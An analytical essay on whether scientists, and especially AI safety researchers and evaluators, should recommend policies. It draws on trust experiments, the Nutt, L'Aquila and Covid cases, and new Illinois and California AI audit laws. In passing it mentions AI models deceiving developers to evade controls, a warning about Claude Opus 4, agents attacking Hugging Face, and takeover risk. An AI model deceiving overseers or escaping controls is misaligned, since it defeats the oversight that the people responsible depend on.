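An adviser whose government may change needs people on both sides to believe her test results. If she recommends a policy that one party strongly opposes, that party's supporters may start to doubt her tests as well. Researchers have looked for this effect in two experiments in other fields.

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. One of the team described the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reported that the posts reflected six levels of advocacy, from only giving information to endorsing a particular policy.

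Only one of the scientist's six posts hurt his credibility, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously*. That post called for more nuclear power plants. Another post also recommended a specific policy, limiting carbon dioxide from power plants, and did not hurt him. Readers seem to have objected more to the nuclear policy itself than to a scientist recommending a policy.

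About 200 people saw each of the six versions of the post. With groups that size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of about 2.8 × √(2/200), or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and could easily have missed a smaller loss of trust. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a press release about the study, the scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but said they were no "green light" for scientists to speak without thinking about the repercussions.

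The second experiment concerned a more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. The table shows the endorsement's effect on trust, in standard deviations.

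| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed participants' opinions of the two candidates.

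Trust in scientists in general fell much less, by about a sixth of the gap that already separated the two groups of voters. An experiment of Kotcher's size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Zhang offers another explanation for the difference, based on Donner's scale of advocacy, on which telling people how to vote is a stronger and riskier form of advocacy than supporting a policy.

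Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been certain of one. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality, such as METR or the AI Security Institute, may therefore lose more trust from one partisan statement than a group already known for campaigning. But Zhang questioned people only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The experiment also doesn't show that the real endorsement did this much harm, since many voters presumably never read it.

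In surveys, most people do not object to scientists who advocate. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found an average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, hardly more than the 19% who disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians. About a quarter took neither side on advocacy, and roughly half were in favour. But those in favour may have been imagining policies they liked, and their answers don't show what they would think of a scientist who recommended one they hated.

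People can want politicians to use science but also want scientists to stay out of politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81% of Germans surveyed in April 2020 thought politicians should base decisions about the coronavirus on science. Respondents were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics, and opposition had grown since 2019.

### How far the results carry over to AI

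None of these studies tested AI researchers. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises the common assumption that all scientific occupations are the same. AI safety differs from climate science in at least two ways that matter here.

Americans have been divided by party over climate change for decades, but concern about advanced AI is not yet concentrated in one party. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, the head of the think tank CeSIA counts 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI. A researcher who recommends a rule on AI is therefore less obviously siding with a party than one who recommends a carbon tax. This may not last, and the same post calls AI policy "already partisan".

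AI researchers also often work for the companies whose products they warn about, which is rare among climate scientists. After Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do, officials asked CeSIA's head whether it was just hype, and they remained suspicious of the company. An employee who recommends strict rules can expect some listeners to think she is advertising her employer's model, and others to think she wants rules that the company's smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

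The audience differs too. The experiments tested strangers who had read one short text, whereas a minister may have worked with an adviser for years and can ask what a recommendation is based on. This evidence gives AI researchers good reason not to endorse candidates, but much less reason to think that one recommendation about AI would ruin their reputation for honest testing.

### Legitimacy, expertise and access

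If only a few researchers understand the tests, a minister may feel unable to refuse what they recommend. The researchers will then in effect have made the choice, although voters did not elect them and cannot remove them as they could a minister who accepts too much risk. One reply is that anybody may tell a government what to do, and that researchers do not lose this right because of what they know. This is a good defence of a researcher who writes in a newspaper, but a weaker one of an official adviser who speaks to the minister alone, using evidence that nobody else has seen, because her critics cannot answer a recommendation they have not heard.

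Technical researchers may also lack the knowledge that a recommendation requires. In the release decision, they could estimate the chance of harm without knowing what a delay would cost or whether contracts allowed one. Experts can misjudge consequences even in their own field, as the virologists did when they forecast the results of Active Site's trial. But officials have gaps in their knowledge too. If every chip expert declines to comment on a proposed rule for tracking chips, a minister may adopt one that no chip can meet. The limits of technical expertise are a good reason for researchers to write recommendations with lawyers and civil servants, rather than to write none.

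A more practical fear is losing access to officials. The British government dismissed its drugs adviser David Nutt in 2009 after he publicly criticised its policy. CeSIA's head thinks that officials invite the think tank to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that groups known only for advocacy can get only so far in international institutions.

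However, an adviser who keeps her access by always leaving out the most important thing she believes may attend many meetings and change nothing. CeSIA's staff once removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, a decision its head now regrets. The post's solution is for the field to divide the work, so that some people keep their access and others campaign. This works only if there are enough people for both jobs and officials can tell the two groups apart.

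### What happens when nobody makes a proposal

When researchers present a finding without a proposal, officials still have to work out which agency should act, under which law and at what cost. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, therefore suggests drafting policies that have no chance of being adopted today, so that they are ready if an incident changes ministers' minds. In California, legislators used the principles that the governor's working group had given them.

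A proposal may not be enough, though. Experts have recommended for years that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders, and the American AI Action Plan mentioned the idea, but CeSIA's head complains that screening is still not compulsory. CeSIA's head offers this as an example of governments ignoring good ideas, and it also shows that they can ignore a clear recommendation as easily as a research finding.

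If researchers stay out of politics, others will advise policymakers instead. A commentary from Massey University argues that interest groups have filled the space scientists left, sometimes without scientific support for what they want. According to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited by CeSIA's head, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

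The figures are better evidence that the lobbyists' advice was one-sided than that it was uninformed, since the companies know more about their own models than any academic does. An academic who had attended more of those meetings could have corrected some of the imbalance by explaining what the companies left out, without recommending anything.

The moral argument for recommending policies is that a researcher who believes a system could kill many people, and knows what would prevent it, seems negligent if she keeps the remedy to herself. The best reply is that she has a duty to warn of the danger but not to recommend a policy. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge must report it and say how much weight the bridge can still bear, but the authority that owns the bridge decides whether to close it or ban lorries.

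Yet if the lorries keep coming, most people would expect the engineer to say "close the bridge". The activist Holly Elmore, whose argument CeSIA's head repeats, thinks that a warning must meet several conditions to change minds, one of which is that it points to an obvious next action. Anyone who accepts a duty to recommend action must also accept responsibility for false alarms. Closing a sound bridge does harm, and people may ignore the engineer's next warning.

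### More advocates or more researchers?

Within AI safety, this has partly become an argument about jobs. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The compiler sorted people mostly by the job titles on websites and LinkedIn pages. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, who he thought would soon need other jobs because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund it. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

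He wanted as many academic researchers as possible to move into advocacy. He thought that governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, and that a few advocates can use only a limited amount of it. The ratio alone doesn't show that he was right. If influence depended on the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates, an equal split would be best, and moving about 73 researchers into advocacy to reach it would increase influence by nearly half. But the present split could be right if good research is scarcer than good advocacy, and nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

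*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses the same count to support a broader claim. Its author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. The post proposes one advocate for each researcher, or even three. The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

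The post cites a study by Broockman and Kalla that suggests how hard advocacy is. In doorstep conversations, ten minutes of careful discussion shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA's head concludes that advocates must repeat themselves and that funders should stop treating repetition as waste. A sceptical funder could instead conclude that each hour of advocacy achieves very little.

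Critics also worry about what would happen if advocates succeeded. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, takes superintelligence seriously but thinks that governments in a hurry will adopt bad rules and keep them. CeSIA's head replies that if the chance of AI taking over is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad rule. They disagree because Ball puts the chance much lower, and if it is low enough, a bad rule could be the greater danger.

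The post also gives a small example of how advocacy can skew evidence. To show that almost nobody discusses the worst risks, it reported that one of 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue mentioned "takeover". A reader then used an AI model to check every submission and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or similar concerns. The author agreed that the search had been too narrow and added the new figure, but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or disempowerment. The first figure was accurate, but researchers can easily stop looking once they find a figure that suits their argument. Because the post was public, somebody who was not persuaded could catch the problem within days or weeks, a check that confidential advice does not get.

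Much of the post by CeSIA's head urges people to explain to officials what they believe about the risks, because a minister who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reasons cannot defend it once it becomes inconvenient. A researcher could do this often and in person without recommending a policy. The post also discusses an objection from Richard Ngo, who fears that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for instance by inspiring people to found new AI companies. If he is right, a researcher who only warns may be taking a bigger risk than one who also recommends policies.

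### What company researchers say in public

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe work for the companies that build AI, hoping to make it safer. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue that those who would prefer a ban on human-level AI to the current race should say so publicly. In the discussion that followed, one participant wrote that several elected officials had noticed that such statements were missing. If the people closest to AI never ask for the race to stop, a politician may conclude that they think AI is safe enough.

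The replies showed that a politician cannot tell what an employee thinks from their silence. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

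A Google DeepMind researcher gave the fullest defence of staying quiet. The researcher did not think a ban was politically achievable, and expected that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and weaken the researcher's influence inside the company. The researcher also thought senior managers might start to see safety staff in general as "radical troublemakers", and so preferred to write internal memos and work directly on safer methods.

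The researcher also said that companies usually give interview permission to employees they trust not to produce damaging headlines. Someone who called the whole industry reckless on a podcast would probably lose that permission, and might lose their job if they carried on after being told to stop. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee similarly recalled policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

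The DeepMind researcher thought such caution was normal for a large company and told audiences to allow for it. But audiences can hardly allow for a restriction they don't know about, and the researcher conceded that viewers of a recent interview might have drawn wrong conclusions. The main critic thought that a researcher who believes the race is insane, but can give interviews only if they never say so, should consider leaving and explaining why. As a milder option, the critic suggested prefacing the technical discussion with a sentence or two saying that it would be better if everyone stopped.

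Neither of them could show which course does more good, because outsiders see little of an employee's influence inside a company and few researchers have tested what happens when they speak out. The companies could remove part of the problem by publishing their rules on interviews, so that listeners would know which opinions an employee was not free to give.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

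In July 2026 employees of AI companies recommended a policy in a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A joint letter avoids some of the difficulties raised in the forum discussion. It is openly a recommendation, so nobody can fairly accuse its signatories of stealth advocacy, and companies find it harder to punish many people than one. The DeepMind researcher had doubted that more than 50 employees across the leading companies would publicly ask for everyone to stop, while the critic thought even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

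However, signatures are a poor measure of opinion. Suppose 200 of a company's 4,000 employees sign a letter. The other 3,800 may disagree with it, fear the consequences of signing or never have seen it, and a reader can't tell from the letter how many fall into each group. A count of signatures also gives an engineer who maintains the payroll system the same weight as one who tests models for deception. A minister would learn more about what employees think from an anonymous survey, and more about what the models can do from the tests.

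Two months later Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The letter may have helped persuade him or made it easier for him to say so. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that same July, and the order of events cannot show which mattered more.

### Opposed scientists in the test-ban debate

Opponents of a policy can also win scientists' support, as happened in the debate over nuclear testing. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against the tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that national security required the tests to continue. When the US Senate considered the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, it heard from eminent scientists on both sides.

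A commenter on AI policy writer Anton Leicht's blog sees the same danger for independent AI experts. The comment quotes a historical account in which the scientists' expertise "in the end proved a weakness", because others with equal credentials questioned whether a ban was feasible or worth having. According to this account, the dispute weakened both the treaty and the public's image of scientists as objective. Scientists who wanted influence also found they had to support nuclear deterrence, whatever moral concerns had first motivated them.

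Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but they disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is, much as Pauling and Teller disagreed about nuclear fallout. A minister who hears them recommend different policies may decide that experts agree on nothing, and ignore even the test results that both would accept.

The precedent has serious gaps as an argument for silence, though. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, so the scientists who had recommended a ban got much of what they wanted, although the treaty still allowed underground tests. If Pauling had kept quiet, Teller would hardly have done the same, and senators would have heard only Teller's side.

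The dispute also mixed the scientific question of whether instruments could detect a secret underground explosion with the question of whether the United States should give up testing if detection was imperfect. The Senate needed scientists to answer the first, but the second depended on how much risk the country would accept. If scientists had answered the two separately, they could have disagreed about the second without making the public doubt their answers to the first.

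### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio answers both kinds of question but tries to keep them apart. He chairs one assessment that makes no recommendations and co-chairs another, but he recommends policies in his own name. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He supported SB 1047 in 2024. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

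Some critics think he is too restrained as a chair. When he announced an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that same month, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, praised the effort but found it disheartening that the update did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. CeSIA's head cites this as an example of experts censoring themselves. Another explanation is that the update was short and covered recent developments, and that a large group of experts does not agree on everything its chair believes. The full editions do discuss loss of control. Governments also asked the chair to keep his personal views out of the joint text.

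People who think the danger is exaggerated can make the opposite complaint, that a chair who wants superintelligence banned may find alarming studies more convincing than reassuring ones, however honest he is. That could slant the report even though it makes no recommendations.

In his defence, so many experts and reviewers comment on the drafts that it would be hard for him to add his own preferences to the report unnoticed. It would also be hard to find a chair without opinions, and it is better that his are public than concealed, because readers can look for their influence.

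The UN panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but an opinion is not obviously a conflict. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy usefully separates bias, meaning a strongly held view, from a conflict of interest, in which someone stands to gain. The IPCC manages bias by choosing authors with a balance of views, and asks people to declare their interests. By that standard, Bengio's signatures are a reason to include colleagues who disagree with him. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, is an interest to declare, because a report stressing the dangers of existing systems could help it raise money.

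He could reduce the remaining doubt by letting someone else lead the work on any measure he has campaigned for. The report's writers could also publish the reviewers' main objections alongside their own replies, much as OpenAI listed the advice on gpt-oss that it had declined. Readers who distrust his politics could then check whether the people who disagreed with him got a fair hearing.

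## Who answers for the outcome when advisers do not decide?

Suppose the company in the release example launches its model, and somebody later uses it to help make a weapon. Investigators will want to know whether the researchers tested the model properly, whether their findings reached the chief executive and the public intact, and whether she was right to release the model given what she knew. Only the decision-maker answers for the decision. Researchers answer for the quality of their assessment, and anyone who summarises or announces it, including the company's press office, answers for describing it accurately.

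The outcome is weaker evidence about the quality of the advice than people tend to think. Suppose that before a launch, the true chance of serious harm seemed equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If harm follows, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of 10%, which counts against a researcher who reported 2% but does not show that she was careless. If no harm follows, the probability that 2% was right rises only from 50% to 52%, which is little evidence in her favour. Investigators therefore have to rely mostly on records of what each person knew and said at the time.

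Accountability can fail when a decision-maker presents her own choice as something the experts' findings required. It can also fail when experts deny influence they had, for instance by giving a minister only one workable option and then pointing out that he made the decision. If nobody kept proper minutes, it may be impossible to establish who advised what, and everyone involved can blame somebody else.

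### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the British government on classifying illegal drugs. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the category with the lightest penalties. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B, arguing that doubts about the effects of stronger varieties justified caution. In a July 2009 lecture, published as a pamphlet that October, Nutt criticised the decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October. Johnson wrote to the *Guardian* that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Several other members of the council resigned in protest.

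It was clear who had decided what, because the council had published its advice and Smith had rejected it and told Parliament why. The quarrel was about communication. Nutt's ranking was mostly an assessment, although it depended on judgements such as how to weigh deaths against addiction. His criticism of the new classification was closer to a recommendation, which ministers had already rejected. Johnson had some reason to want an adviser who would not campaign against him. But he also removed the person in charge of the assessment, and other advisers could not tell which part of the lecture had led him to do so.

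In March 2010 the government published principles for scientific advice, though it kept cannabis in class B. Under the principles, advisers may speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they have departed from scientific advice, and should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice. Neither side should undermine mutual trust, a rule vague enough that Johnson could have cited it against Nutt.

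### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March six experts met officials there for about an hour. They thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that nobody could rule one out.

Before the meeting began, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea that seismologists reject. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. A wiretapped call later revealed that his superior had described the meeting in advance as a media operation to calm the public.

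On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a strong tremor but had stayed in bed because of the reassurances. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and all six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge condemned them for a superficial assessment and false reassurance, though many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years, suspended, and Italy's highest court confirmed the result a year later.

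The courts thus ended up separating responsibility for the assessment from responsibility for what the official told the public. That seems broadly right, but it leaves open who should have corrected him. Experts are often the only people who can say with authority that an official has misdescribed their findings. These experts had almost a week to do so, though it is unclear how many of them had seen the interview. Residents could not check his statement against a written record, because the participants signed the final minutes only after the earthquake.

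### "Following the science"

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers often told the public that they were following the science. Their main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In November 2025, a public inquiry into their decisions, chaired by Baroness Hallett, found that the phrase gave the misleading impression that ministers relied solely on SAGE (passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The government had been much less open about the economic and social advice it received. The inquiry thought the misleading impression might have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered.

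During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers sometimes went against scientists' advice. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, ministers lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and imposed only weak restrictions that autumn despite warnings. The BBC reported the inquiry's finding that the government had devised Eat Out to Help Out, a discount on restaurant meals in August 2020, "in the absence of any scientific advice". The BBC also noted that Rishi Sunak, who proposed the scheme as chancellor, has said it prevented "devastating" job losses. A minister may reasonably accept some extra infections to save jobs, but should not let the public think scientists made that choice.

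The advisers also understated their influence. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that the role of SAGE and the government's chief scientific adviser was not "to tell decision-makers what they should do". Yet the inquiry found that all four UK governments had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose the lockdown of 23 March 2020. Both statements can be true if the scientists said only that hospitals would be overwhelmed without a lockdown. But no minister would have accepted overwhelmed hospitals, so in practice that warning was close to a recommendation.

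On other questions SAGE did need ministers to set the goal, and the inquiry found that the lack of clearly stated objectives had made SAGE's advice less useful. Scientists cannot say which restrictions are sufficient until they know whether the aim is, for example, to keep hospitals below capacity or to keep infections as low as possible.

Responsibility for the delay before the first lockdown is harder to assign. The inquiry cites modelling which suggests that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than earlier estimates, which were too low because tests were scarce. Poor assessment and slow decisions therefore both contributed to the delay, and nobody can divide the 23,000 deaths between them. Some of the evidence is also missing, including about 5,000 WhatsApp messages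 that technicians could not recover from Boris Johnson's phone.

### What an evaluator still owes

An evaluator may truthfully say, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, that it is not responsible for release decisions, but it still answers for its assessment. In the release example, the evaluator has to report the result while the company can still act on it, state what it did not test, and keep its data so that others can check the work. If it discovers a mistake after the launch, it should tell everyone who relied on the original result.

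The evaluator also has some responsibility for how others describe its findings. Suppose the company announces that independent experts "tested the model and found it safe", when the evaluator found only that novices got further with the model's help. If the evaluator says nothing, the public will be misled much as the residents of L'Aquila were. Confidentiality terms could prevent it from replying, so before it signs the contract, it should insist on a right to correct false statements about its work.

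Some findings include details that are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The people who repair the safeguards need those prompts. The chief executive and the board need to know how serious the flaw is and how sure the evaluator is, and a regulator needs enough evidence to check the claim. The public can learn that the safeguards failed without learning how. A company that keeps the conclusion secret as well as the prompts therefore needs a further reason, for example that the repair will take only a few days.

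A chief executive who releases a model against an evaluator's advice has not necessarily done anything wrong. She may have better evidence about the safeguards, or she may give less weight to the possible harm. The evaluator should first make sure that she received the warning and understood it. If she did not, or if the company has misrepresented the finding, the evaluator can go to the board. If the danger extends to people outside the company, the evaluator also has a duty to warn whoever can protect them. In most places it is still unclear who that is, and whether the evaluator's contract would allow such a warning.

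### What Illinois and California require

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond earlier laws in California and New York because it makes developers pay for an independent audit every year. California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September, instead regulates auditors. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and on the text of the California law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

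| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if they have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Who may carry it out? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, and in which the developer has none | From 2029, only auditors on a state register |
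| What does the auditor check? | Whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency | Internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law |
| What must the report include? | Material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest | Results, possible remedies, and anything the auditor could not assess |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the state | The company under audit |
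| What are the penalties? | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

An auditor in Illinois can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials may see less, because if they ask for the audit report, the developer can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The law also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters presumably expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

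The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, but it can hire a different firm the following year. An auditor who wants to keep a client so has a reason to be lenient, as the staff of an advisory body do when their leaders can replace them.

The Illinois audit also leaves the most important judgement to the developer. Each company defines its own capability thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. If the framework requires the chief executive only to consider the test results before a release, she can comply by considering them and going ahead. If it requires a delay and she ignores it, the company can be fined, but the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, while a delay would cost $40 million in the release example. The published finding that the company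 broke its own rules might worry her more than the fine.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count as an incident, but not if it does so during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 would therefore not have reached the state in this way. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not say what they advised.

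California's law is stricter about what an auditor must disclose. If a company refuses to show the auditor its monitoring logs, for example, the report must list any material gap this leaves in the evidence. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, so an investigator could later check what they saw. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the company within the past year and had significant responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only while they are taking part in it.

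Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own profession's standards. The draft that AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises also prohibited unauthorised disclosure of information. The final version has no such clause, so confidentiality will mostly depend on contracts and other laws.

California has rules for AI auditors but does not yet require AI developers to hire them. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

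### Influence without authority

Audits can show whether a company followed its own rules, but not who influenced those rules or the laws. A small group of experts can influence both without deciding anything, by choosing which dangers to study, which officials to brief and which proposals to have ready. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, argues that AI safety work has excluded the public by design and has largely taken place in private, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they know.

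Some people within the field share this concern. The article describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in which one of the main complaints was that the field is too insular. Richard Ngo said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on them tends to lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR asked readers to imagine that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

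The experts' priorities may also differ from the public's. In a 2025 poll cited in the article, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles. The experts may still be right about the danger, since a majority can underestimate an unfamiliar risk. But when only experts take part in the discussion, they don't have to persuade the people whose concerns they rank lower.

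The usual reply is that experts can only make suggestions, which legislators can ignore. California's legislators did so when they left outside audits out of SB 53. Experts also have powerful opponents, who would gain most if safety researchers withdrew. They include a network of political committees that favours the AI industry and claims to have raised $140 million. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks expert credibility is one of the field's strongest assets, and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin it.

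The fact that advisers do not decide policy is a good answer to the charge that experts rule, but it does not justify keeping their influence private. Legislators may be free to refuse a proposal but lack the staff to come up with another. A popular movement would bring in more people, but would not by itself reveal who had briefed a senator. Voters would benefit from knowing who gave that briefing, what they asked for and who paid for it, even without understanding a capability evaluation. Governments could require this disclosure by extending their lobbying rules to cover unpaid expert briefings, though this would mean some extra paperwork for academics.

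### What different remedies would have changed

Several measures besides audits can make it clearer who is responsible for what. The table lists what each would probably have changed in the three cases.

| Remedy | David Nutt | L'Aquila | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Little, since the council's advice was already public | Residents could have compared the experts' words with the official's | The public could have seen sooner where ministers departed from SAGE |
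| Written reasons for rejecting advice | Little, since Smith had given hers | Nothing, since the official misdescribed the advice and did not reject it | Ministers would have had to defend their choices of July and autumn 2020 as their own |
| Recorded dissent | Little, since nobody doubted what the council had advised | Signed minutes on the day would have shown whether any expert objected to reassuring the public | Ministers might have seen how uncertain the early estimates were |
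| Disclosure of interests | Nothing | A reminder that one of the experts worked for the department that wanted calm | Little, since the main failures lay elsewhere |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Probably nothing, since he disagreed with a policy and did not expose wrongdoing | An official could have revealed the plan to use the meeting as a media operation | Little, unless officials knew that ministers were misdescribing the advice |

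Published advice would have helped most in L'Aquila, where a few accurate sentences on the day of the meeting might have saved lives. The pandemic shows that timing matters. On 21 September 2020 SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider at once, including a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The government published this advice three weeks later, on 12 October, hours after Johnson had announced milder local restrictions. Publication let the leader of the opposition challenge him the next day by calling for a circuit breaker, but Johnson held out until the national lockdown of 5 November. The inquiry thought a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened that lockdown or even prevented it.

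Advisers who expect immediate publication may write more cautiously, and a company cannot publish instructions for defeating its safeguards. A decision-maker's written reasons are easier to keep confidential. A chief executive who rejects a warning could record in a page whether she doubted the finding or accepted it and thought the benefits worth the risk. The board could then check her doubts against the evidence, or decide whether it agreed that the benefits were worth the risk. Illinois already requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their safety framework. Legislators could have required the same when a developer rejects an evaluator's warning, though lawyers might turn many of the justifications into boilerplate.

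Recorded dissent is most useful when a committee would otherwise report a single figure. If four researchers put the chance of serious harm at 2% and a fifth puts it at 20%, their average of 5.6% hides the possibility that the fifth has noticed something the others missed. Some members may be reluctant to disagree on the record, but a report can give the minority's reasoning without naming anyone. Illinois requires only the lead auditor's signature and has no rule about disagreement within the audit team.

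Disclosing an interest does not remove it. The expert at L'Aquila who worked for the Civil Protection Department held a public post, and disclosure would have done little to stop his employer from using the meeting as it wished. Illinois auditors must list any conflicts of interest among the staff on an audit. Readers can then decide how much to trust the result, unless the developer redacts the list.

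Whistleblowers become important when the other records are missing or false. Illinois forbids developers to punish employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and update them every month on the investigation. The law does not name outside evaluators as recipients, so it probably would not protect an employee from punishment for talking to METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

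Evaluators' employees have even less protection. California's law covers an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor has broken the rules for auditors, but not if they report that a developer is about to release a dangerous model. Other whistleblower laws might protect them, but they would probably have to ask a lawyer before reporting. Evaluators and developers could make reporting easier by naming in every contract a public authority to which the evaluator's staff may take an urgent warning without the developer's permission.
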